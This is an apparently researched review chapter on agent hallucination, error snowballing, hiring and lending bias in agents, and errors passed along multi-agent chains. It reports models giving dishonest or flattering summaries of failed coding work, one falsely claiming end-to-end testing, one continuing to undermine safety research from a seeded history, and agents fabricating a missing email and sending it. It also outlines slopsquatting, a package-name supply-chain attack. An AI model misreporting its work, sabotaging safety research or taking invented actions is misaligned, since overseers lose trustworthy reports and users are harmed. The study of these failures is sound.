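Liu and colleagues then gave the trajectories to 13 models. GPT-5 was best at judging whether a trajectory contained a hallucination. It was right 70.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Finding the responsible step was much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best under the standard prompt, but found the step in only 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely above the 8.7% for random guessing.

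| Category of hallucination | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 31.3% | 25.4% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 26.8% | 45.1% | 30.5% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 57.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 39.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 4.9% | 14.6% | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| All | 32.7% | 41.1% | 33.4% | 8.7% |

Tool use was the hardest category by a wide margin. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on it, and GPT-5 did worse than random guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that tool use is hard because it requires tracking the state of the outside system. To notice that an agent skipped a necessary call, a reader has to work out what every earlier call changed, whereas they can check a faulty sum from the text alone. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise agents with other models, because agents also spend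 money and delete files through tool calls.

GPT-5 was better at finding the step responsible for a hallucination when it received the trajectory one step at a time and had to judge each step before seeing the next. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for. It became no better at judging whether a hallucination had occurred at all.

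Accuracy also fell as trajectories got longer. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Some of that drop occurs simply because a longer trajectory has more steps to choose from.

These percentages probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary logs. Liu and colleagues showed every trajectory to four models and discarded those on which all four agreed, along with those that had only one or two steps or no proper answer from the agent. This made the set deliberately difficult, so 443 out of 693 does not show how often agents hallucinate in general. The filtering also complicates the comparison with chatbots. Three of the models scored about 18 points lower here than on older tests of single-turn answers. That fits the idea that hallucinations are harder to spot in an agent's record, but some of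 the gap may come from the selection. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

### What earlier mistakes do to later steps

Rahman and colleagues found that errors cluster, which could mean that mistakes cause further mistakes, or only that some tasks are hard. The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* distinguish between these explanations by planting mistakes in an otherwise identical task.

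The researchers wanted a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would be a failure of execution. They started from the example of choosing a flight, in which an agent repeatedly looks something up and combines it with what it already has, and simplified this to addition. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −5, the right reply is 7. A wrong total contradicts the dictionary in the prompt, so it is a very clear case of intrinsic hallucination.

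Nearly all the models in the first experiment, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time, but they did not stay that accurate. Within 15 turns, the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had got every total right fell below 50%. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller models lacked.

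Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the model's own errors in it. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong.

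With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. The largest models tested this way, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost unaffected by length. But as the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

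Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, behaved differently. The paper calls this process thinking. Versions of Qwen3 with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Their training may have taught them to aim at solving the task instead of continuing the text. It may also have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers, and deleting old turns also helped models without thinking. Telling those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

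Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. When asked to add many numbers in one turn without writing out any steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With reasoning and a required success rate of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

This is good evidence that errors can lead to more errors in models that answer directly, and that the effect isn't inherent to language models. The strongest agents now run on reasoning models, so the simplest version of the snowball argument looks out of date for them. It is less clear how well reasoning prevents the effect in real agents. The paper also reports self-conditioning on more realistic agent tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping. The adding task differs from many agents' tasks because the dictionary stays in the model's context, so a model that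 reasons afresh has everything it needs to get the next step right. A booking agent that no longer has the hotel's page in its context can't tell by reasoning alone that a shuttle it mentioned earlier was invented.

### What developers' own tests find

More recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on how a new model behaved in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and was released only to vetted partners. Anthropic ran most of its hallucination tests on Mythos 5 and compared the results with those of earlier Claude models, mainly Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

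Two of the tests recreate situations that agents often meet. In the first, 500 prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. The model is honest if it says it can't do the task, and hallucinates if it presents made-up output as the result of a tool. In the second, another 500 prompts refer to something that isn't there, such as an attachment that wasn't included or a conversation that never took place. Here an honest model asks for the missing item.

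Mythos 5 answered honestly 87% of the time when the tool was missing and 82% of the time when the reference was missing. In the missing-reference test, it made something up in about 90 of the 500 cases, three times as many as Mythos Preview, which answered honestly 94% of the time. These rates don't apply to everyday use. Anthropic built the missing-tool set from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had hallucinated, so the set is harder than normal work. Each test is also a single turn, whereas an agent that received no output from a real tool might notice the problem at its next step.

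Mythos 5 did better on factual questions answered without a search tool. Anthropic used four sets of questions and scored each model by its right answers minus its wrong ones. Mythos 5 had the highest score on two sets and was level with Mythos Preview on the others. It improved by answering more questions correctly, whereas Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by declining to answer when unsure. Opus 4.8 still gave fewer wrong answers than Mythos 5 on three of the four sets. Anthropic concludes from both these and the missing-context results that Mythos 5 is more likely to attempt an answer, which helps on questions it can answer and hurts when the information it needs is missing.

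| Test | Mythos 5 compared with Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of fact: right minus wrong answers | Better on all four sets | Better on two, level on two |
| Questions of fact: number of wrong answers | Worse on three of four sets | About level on those three |
| Questions that assume something false | Worse | Better |
| Missing tool: honest replies | Worse (87% against 95%) | About level (87% against 85%) |
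| Missing reference: honest replies | Worse (82% against 91%) | Worse (82% against 94%) |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |

So hallucination did not fall on every measure, and the more capable model was worse on several. Which model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In an invented example, one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the rest, while a second answers 50 correctly and 12 incorrectly. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts the first model ahead, by 40 to 38. Subtracting nine points, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a 90% confidence threshold, puts the second ahead, by −58 to −120. A scoring rule that suits a research assistant may be unsuitable for choosing an agent that makes payments.

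The last row of the table covers tasks that the model performs through a graphical interface, in a setting that Anthropic had altered to make them impossible. For example, the model might be asked to forward an email that doesn't exist. It should tell the user. It fails if it works around the obstacle, such as by writing the missing email itself and sending it, which turns an invented fact into an action that reaches someone else. Prompts that discouraged this behaviour reduced it.

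The clearest progress has been in reducing false reports about finished work. Anthropic gave the model records of coding sessions with problems such as failed tests or missing features that the user had requested, and asked it to summarise what it had done. Some of the requests encouraged a favourable summary by congratulating the model on a great job. All the records came from training runs in which the original model had misled the user, and Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models summarised them dishonestly more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so slightly more often than Opus 4.8 but far less often than the other versions tested. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for software teams, gives the rates as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

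An improvement of that size matters a good deal to people who read only the final report. But these records are shorter than the real sessions in which Anthropic has seen similar failures. Anthropic describes these tests as relatively simple and less predictive of long sessions, where it expects the failures to be most common. In internal use, Mythos 5 once reported that it had tested its work end to end when it had not.

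A report can also mislead without containing anything false. In another test, models had to analyse data using flawed code. One script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old, which lowered the average. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and told the user. Mythos 5 also noticed the problem and mentioned that the zeros skewed the results, but it called the practice a "convention" and kept it. Mythos 5 found the flaws in every case in this test. It differed from Opus 4.8 in how plainly it described them and whether it fixed them, which a count of false statements would miss.

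Longer histories raise a related worry that a model will continue whatever it appears to have been doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Mythos 5 before release, gave the model records in which it had already begun to undermine safety research. The model continued in 14% of cases, compared with 1% or 2% for three earlier Claude models, though it never started such behaviour unprompted. This is misconduct, not factual error, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models disregard wrong sums, but it does show that a reasoning model's apparent past can still influence what it does next.

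A model may sometimes fabricate an answer even when it has the information to answer honestly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked about an image that the software had replaced with a placeholder. Mythos 5, answering without extended reasoning, described the image in detail. Anthropic's researchers then used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and the descriptions for the words of the invented answer repeatedly referred to fabrication. If the model does register in some way that the image is missing, training might get it to say so. But one case is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns that the tool can itself hallucinate.

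Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, reports that testers found these newer models clearer communicators than their predecessors, but that is little evidence of accuracy. Mowshowitz's review of the accompanying system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on research problems in biology. The model was a strong help with reading the literature and analysing data, but it showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited work that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A loosely relevant citation is harder to catch than an invented one, because the paper exists and the reader has to know the field to see that it doesn't support the point.

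### When an attacker registers an invented name

Models that write code sometimes hallucinate software packages that don't exist, which an attacker can exploit. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often an earlier generation of models named software packages that did not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The samples named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of cases the package did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

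Invented package names are more useful to an attacker if they recur, and many did. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model similar questions, see which names recur, and expect other people's models to produce some of the same names.

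A made-up package name is mostly harmless until someone registers it. The agent tries to install the package, gets an error because it doesn't exist, and looks for an alternative. Visible errors like this help agents recover. But anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name. Once an attacker does, the installation succeeds without an error, and the attacker's code runs with whatever access the agent has. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they trust. The attacker doesn't need prior access to the model, its training data or the user's computer.

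A chatbot's user has to install a hallucinated package by hand and may look it up first, whereas a coding agent can install it directly. The agent could also check that the package exists, which would catch a name nobody has registered. If an attacker has registered the name, that check will pass, so the agent would also need to find out who published the package, when, and whether anyone else uses it.

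The rates that Spracklen and colleagues found are too old to apply to current models, and they come from code written in a single turn by models that couldn't consult a registry. In a similar test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, a user asks for the exact command to run a software tool that did not appear in the model's training data. When Mythos 5 couldn't look the command up, it never confidently invented one. In a second version, the user passes on a slightly wrong command from a colleague, and the model can check it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation before running anything, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command first and correct itself afterwards. Running the command first wastes a few seconds if an option is mistyped, but a malicious package can do its damage as soon as the agent installs it.

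## Experiments on bias in an agent's decisions and memory

Researchers look for bias by comparing an agent's decisions about people who differ in only one respect. They use this method because an agent can't look up whether it treated a job applicant fairly, as it could look up who published a software package.

### Matched profiles

In a matched-profile test, a researcher copies a job application and changes only a sign of group membership, usually the name, so that the same work history belongs to a woman in one copy and a man in the other. If a model invites more of the women to interview over many such pairs, that change caused the difference.

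Economists devised the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an early experiment in Boston and Chicago in which invented résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer and type of job.

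Researchers can also question a language model directly about the groups and compare its answers with its decisions. The model's answers may deny any difference between men and women even when it treats their applications differently.

### Which groups the models favour

Gao and colleagues showed 14 models real job postings and pairs of invented candidates, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed by race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, behaved much like the human employers, approving white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by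 up to 5.80 points.

The researchers suspect that post-training first overcorrected the bias in pretraining text and then moved closer to neutral. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender, which fits that account. But only one of the models tested predates 2024, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of different stages of training.

Other studies also found models that favour women or minority applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and found moderate disparities by race and gender. The 11 models rated women and minority applicants slightly above white men, often by a few percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*. The pattern held when the researchers reworded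 the task, described a mainly white district or removed the interview transcripts.

David Rozado found a similar preference in pairs of résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), nearly all of the 22 models tested favoured women across 70 professions. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had 20 models choose between two people for outcomes such as a promotion, a mortgage or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped. The models chose women for 56.4% of the favourable outcomes. For unfavourable outcomes they were close to even, choosing men 51.3% of the time. Ethnicity made very little difference.

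The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. In the favourable cases, the models chose the first candidate in the prompt 57.2% of the time. This preference can produce a group disparity even though it isn't aimed at any group. If an agent reads applicants from a list sorted by years of experience, and the men on the list have more, it may favour men by more than their experience justifies.

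Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got the opposite result on gender when they had models estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Men received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

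These versions differed in wording as well as name. The men's copies used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe each gender. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight combinations. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

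| Study | What the models decided | Who did better | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Whether to interview | White names, men | About 2 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Whether to interview | Black names and women, or nobody | Up to 3.0 points by race and 5.8 by gender |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating of a teaching applicant | Women, minority applicants | Often a few points |
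| Rozado | Which of two people to choose for a benefit | Women | 56.4% against 43.6% |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary | Men | 1.0% to 2.8% |

These findings can all be true because they concern different models and decisions. Rozado notes that models in the earlier résumé study preferred women when comparing two people, but rated men and women almost equally when scoring one résumé at a time. An agent might therefore favour a woman when it draws up a shortlist and then suggest a lower salary for her than for a man, so the two gaps would not compound.

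Telling a model to be fair may not help. According to Keita and colleagues' review of earlier work, simple instructions against bias failed in an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) once the prompt contained realistic detail. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

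### What a model answers and how it acts

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared models' stated views with their decisions. They first asked a model to write a persona for a member of some group, including how that person would behave in a given situation. They then told the model to act as that person and make a choice, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. They tested four such choices with three kinds of group, based on gender, race and politics, for a total of 12 cases. They generated 100 personas for each group in each case.

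To test the model's stated views, the researchers described someone who had made a choice, such as leaving home, and asked which group that person most likely belonged to. The model could answer "unknown".

The researchers measured disparity as the highest group rate minus the lowest. For example, 99 of 100 Asian personas obeyed official advice to stay away from a protest, while no Black or Native American persona did, a disparity of 0.99. GPT-4o's average disparity over the 12 cases was 0.549 when it acted and 0.083 when it answered questions. The much older GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern, averaging 0.069 when it acted and 0.808 when it answered questions.

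This is weaker evidence about agents than it looks, partly because a model could answer "unknown" to the direct question but had to choose when it acted. The personas also belonged to the groups. A model that plays a conservative who ignores a flood warning may be stereotyping conservatives, but it isn't making a decision about someone else, as a hiring agent does when it rejects an applicant.

The study is more useful for showing where the stereotype entered. In the flood case, GPT-4o showed no disparity by gender or race when it received only a name and a group label, or a persona written without the flood in mind. The disparity appeared when the model first described how such a person would react to an emergency and then acted on that description. A customer-service agent could do something similar if it wrote a profile of each customer before deciding how to treat them.

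### Hiring, lending and triage

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests the decisions that models make about people. In hiring, a model decides whether an applicant goes forward and gives a score out of 100. In lending, it approves or refuses a loan and picks one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates the urgency from 1 to 5. Each invented profile appears under six kinds of name, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female).

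The benchmark adds agent features by changing the prompt. The simplest prompt asks for a decision. Others tell the model to reason first, to play an advocate and a sceptic who reach agreement, or to indicate whether more information is needed before deciding. A control prompt is as long as the reasoning prompt but doesn't ask for reasoning, so it tests whether length alone has an effect.

Measuring the disparity is harder than it sounds, because a model can give the same application a different score each time. Suppose two runs on an identical application differ by 4 points on average. Six runs will spread more widely, simply because there are more chances of an unusually high or low score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.534σ for six runs and 1.128σ for two. The ratio is

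2.534 ÷ 1.128 = 2.25

Six names should produce a spread of about 9 points even if the model ignores names completely. An early draft of the paper compared the spread over six names with the difference between two runs, got a ratio of about 2.4 and read it as substantial bias. Nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six results with two. The corrected method compares the spread over six names with the spread over six draws of the model's own noise.

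A second test looks for preferences too small to widen the spread. It shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checks how often the shuffled groups' average scores differ as much as the real groups' averages do. A model that takes one point off every applicant from one group could pass the first test and fail this one.

The June abstract of *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which covered 864 decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and found no effect above noise. Morla and colleagues later expanded it to 7,909 decisions by three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Of the 34 combinations of model, setting and prompt, four showed a consistent difference between groups on the second test, all of them in hiring. In each of the four, White men's names had the lowest average score, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest group.

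These effects are small, at most about a third of the size of the model's own random variation, but a small effect can change decisions near a cut-off. With the simplest hiring prompt, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. This was the only one of the 34 combinations that failed, and the result is based on 24 invented profiles.

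The prompts that imitated an agent did not produce more disparity overall. Two of the four differences appeared with the simplest prompt and two with the advocate and sceptic prompt. Sonnet's hiring ratio was closer to equal with the advocate and sceptic prompt, at 0.88. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with 24 profiles it had a 66% chance of detecting a shift half as large as the model's random variation.

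More importantly, none of the prompts created a working agent. Each decision was a single call to the model, and if the model asked for more information, it received none. One model played both the advocate and the sceptic, whereas other experiments study groups of separate models. The benchmark therefore compares ways of asking for a decision, but it can't show what happens when an agent remembers earlier decisions or learns how they turned out.

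### A recruiting agent that remembers

Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built a recruiting agent that remembers whom each recruiter has shortlisted. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers simulated 1,000 recruiters and 10,000 job postings, and took the candidates from a public collection of short biographies. A simulated recruiter's chance of having picked a man or a woman followed the gender balance in the profession, so a recruiter's history could lean towards men because the profession did.

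When it uses memory at every stage, the agent rewrites the recruiter's request to suit their history and turns it into a job description. It then searches for the 20 closest matches and ranks them again. The researchers measured how much attention each gender would receive from someone reading the list. A candidate at rank r has the weight

1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)

First place therefore counts as 1, third place as 0.5 and twentieth place as about 0.23. Dividing each gender's sum by the total gives its share of attention. Each figure in the table is the difference in men's share between recruiters whose histories favoured men and those whose histories favoured women.

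| How the agent worked | Gap after the search | Gap after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search without memory, re-ranking with memory | 22 points | 33 points |
| Search returns ten men and ten women, re-ranking with memory | 1 point | 18 points |
| Memory at every stage, gender left out when rewriting the request | 24 points | 38 points |
| Memory at every stage, gender included | 35 points | 48 points |
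| Memory at every stage, explicit signs of gender removed from all biographies | 16 points | 16 points |

The 22-point gap in the first row existed before memory had any effect, because the two sets of recruiters were hiring for different professions. The second row isolates the effect of memory better because every search returned equal numbers of men and women, so the 18-point gap came from re-ranking.

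The agent often turned a pattern in the history into an explicit preference. In 60.5% of cases, the rewritten request included a preferred gender. For example, if a recruiter had happened to shortlist several men, the agent could add a preference for men to the request.

Re-ranking might have moved better candidates up, so the researchers counted how often a candidate ranked below someone of the other gender whose biography matched the profession less well. With gender included, this unfairness increased after re-ranking in 77% of cases. Removing explicit signs of gender reduced the figure to 57%, although words such as "actress" and "husband" remained. Similarity between a biography and a profession is a crude measure of merit, but the drop suggests that gender caused part of the change.

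Personalisation made the results more useful by the study's own measure. The average similarity between the top candidates and those the recruiter had picked before rose from 0.41 to 0.52. But this measure also rises when the ranking repeats any bias in those past choices. Each experiment ended with one ranked list, so we don't know how much the gap would grow if the recruiter's next choices went back into memory.

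### Prejudice that spreads through memory

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed agents for 100 turns. Simulated users asked ordinary test questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced remark. For example, a user might blame a setback at work on a colleague's ethnic group before asking a maths question. The agents stored every exchange.

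Every 20 turns, the researchers tested the agent on scenarios from a set of 3,776. In each scenario, they varied a single characteristic of a person, such as race, religion or disability, and the agent scored the person from 0 to 100 on a measure such as expected salary or trustworthiness. The agent could read its memory during these tests but not add to it. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, so two groups that average 60 and 50 give a bias score of 5.

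The study tested six models and three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias score rose by 5.65 after 80 turns with Mem0 when 30% of the questions contained prejudice. If two groups had started level, that rise would put them about 11 points apart. The score rose by only 2.31 with LangMem and 1.72 with Letta, so the increase depended heavily on how the software stored and retrieved notes. Claude Haiku 3's score rose by 0.72 with Mem0, 2.43 with LangMem and 0.23 with Letta, so no system was worst for both models.

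GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, also changed little, while larger open models changed more. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more readily from their context, including from a user's prejudices. If so, models that make better use of memory would also be more likely to pick up bias from it.

Prejudice about one group also affected decisions about others. The researchers added one kind of bias at a time and tested for all nine. Bias rose in 70.19% of the pairings between an added bias and a different one, compared with the roughly half that random changes would produce. For instance, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable often went with harsher treatment of racial minorities in hiring. Prejudice about age, however, often reduced the other biases. The researchers think this happened because the stories about age stressed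 speed and efficiency, which drew the agent's attention away from traits such as religion.

The experiment shows how readily an agent absorbs its users' prejudices, but not that its inherited bias grows by itself. Few real users would express prejudice in 30% of their questions. A higher bias score also doesn't show which groups were disadvantaged, because the score rose too when an agent that the researchers had told to stay neutral sometimes overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups. Fairness checks on what enters memory belong with the other tests of defences.

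### Forty rounds of hiring

An agent can also become biased when neither its training nor its users favour any group. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists had designed for people. The game grew out of work such as *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022), which traces some false stereotypes to people trying too few alternatives.

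The model acts as a hiring consultant to the mayor of an invented city. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks an applicant and is immediately told whether they succeeded. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

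Suppose the first vacancy for a doctor goes to a Tufa, who succeeds. For the next vacancy, the record contains one successful Tufa doctor and nothing about the other groups, so the model picks a Tufa again. That hire also has a 90% chance of success. After five successes, the record seems to show that Tufas make good doctors, although the model has never learned whether anyone else would do worse. But if a Weki fails as a lawyer early on, which happens one time in ten, the model may never try another and so never get the evidence that could correct the bad impression.

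The model can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds whichever applicants it hires, so its results give it no reason to reconsider its rule, even though three groups lose the chance to become doctors. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models became rigid in the same way in repeated choice tasks, where small chance differences turned into stable preferences.

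Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four types, such as those that people see as needing both warmth and competence, and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them. Their stratification index is

2 − average entropy of each group's job types, in bits

Entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, and zero when they all fall into one type. The index is therefore 0 for complete equality and 2 for complete segregation. Fair random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 rounds leave some unevenness by chance. People scored 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39. Among them, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

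The models' assignments of groups to jobs differed between runs of the game about as much as they did between human players. On a scale where 0 means identical assignments, the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. If the models had brought these preferences from training, the same groups should have ended up in the same jobs each time, so this is good evidence that most of the bias was learned during the game. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. It scored only 0.30 when it didn't reason first, so it may already have had some preference, perhaps for certain names or positions in the list.

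One objection is that repeating a successful choice is sensible when the only goal is success. The models did try more alternatives and stratify less when the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%. In another version, the groups did differ, with success rates between 75% and 90% depending on the job. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. But 40 rounds spread over 16 combinations of group and job type allow only two or three tries each, which is too few for anyone to detect such differences, so a careful player would not infer a rule from them.

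The game also gives the model little information beyond group membership. When Wu and colleagues added each person's age and education to a version about resettling refugees, the index fell by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. An agent that reads full résumés should therefore stratify less than the original game suggests, though some models still relied on ethnicity when they had better information.

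Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors, even though they scored better on BBQ, a standard test of stereotypes in single answers. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a test designed for chatbots can miss a bias that matters in agents. A chatbot that answers once gets no feedback on its choice, so it can't form a rule from chance early results.

General appeals to fairness had mixed effects. Making diversity part of the stated goal worked much better and brought almost every model except Gemini below the score for random hiring. Adding that goal could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups differed in something relevant, such as education.

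In the game, the record of earlier hires lasted for only one conversation. An agent with persistent memory could save the conclusion that Tufas make good doctors and start its next hiring task with it. If the agent didn't also save the few results behind that conclusion, neither it nor its user could tell that the conclusion began with a lucky first hire.

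## Experiments on errors and bias passed between models

When an agent passes a conclusion to another agent, it often leaves out the evidence, which is much the same problem as when it saves a conclusion for a later session. Developers still divide work among agents, partly so that each can specialise and partly in the hope that a second model will catch what the first one missed. Experiments have found both good and bad results, depending largely on what information each agent receives.

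### Chains, coordinators and groups

In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before. A travel company might have one agent search for hotels, a second compare the prices and a third write the itinerary. In other systems, a central coordinator divides the task among other agents and decides what to do with their results. *InconLens* (2026) describes this design as one of the most widely used in practice. In a group, several agents answer the same question. They may debate by reading one another's answers and revising their own, or software may count their votes.

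*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of agents that had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A group with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning, where each step depends on the last, agents that worked separately did 70.0% worse than one agent. The researchers point out that a single agent keeps the full history of a task in its context, whereas agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages.

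### What a handoff leaves out

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, use a report on Boeing to illustrate how an error becomes harder to detect as agents pass it on. The first agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Anyone with the accounts could catch this error. The second agent uses the figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% on the previous year, which is harder to check because it depends on two numbers. The third writes that costs rose because of disrupted supply chains. The fourth has no accounts to consult, finds the report consistent and approves it.

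More capable models only partly solve this. Singh and Pawar showed five models the false figures without the sources, before any handoff. The best, Qwen3.5, flagged 87.0%, and the weakest, Llama 3 70B, flagged 51.4%. Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts, since a wrong amount often looks normal for a large company.

*Visual Multi-Agent System* reports that one agent's misreading of an image grows as later agents rely on that agent's written description instead of the image.

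### False figures in a chain of four

Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The chain answered 140 questions about companies' financial filings. For each question, software changed two or three numbers in the researcher's output, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

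Without the true figures, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. More than half of that drop came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned raw numbers into calculations.

Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative and, once the reviewer has approved it, invisible. They then ran the chain again with a check at each handoff, in which software compared the numbers with reference values. The escape probability is the share of planted errors that a check failed to catch. Multiplying the three gives the predicted chance that a false figure survives them all:

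0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

About 11% of false figures should therefore reach the final report despite the checks. In the experiment, 16.2% did, compared with 60.7% without checks.

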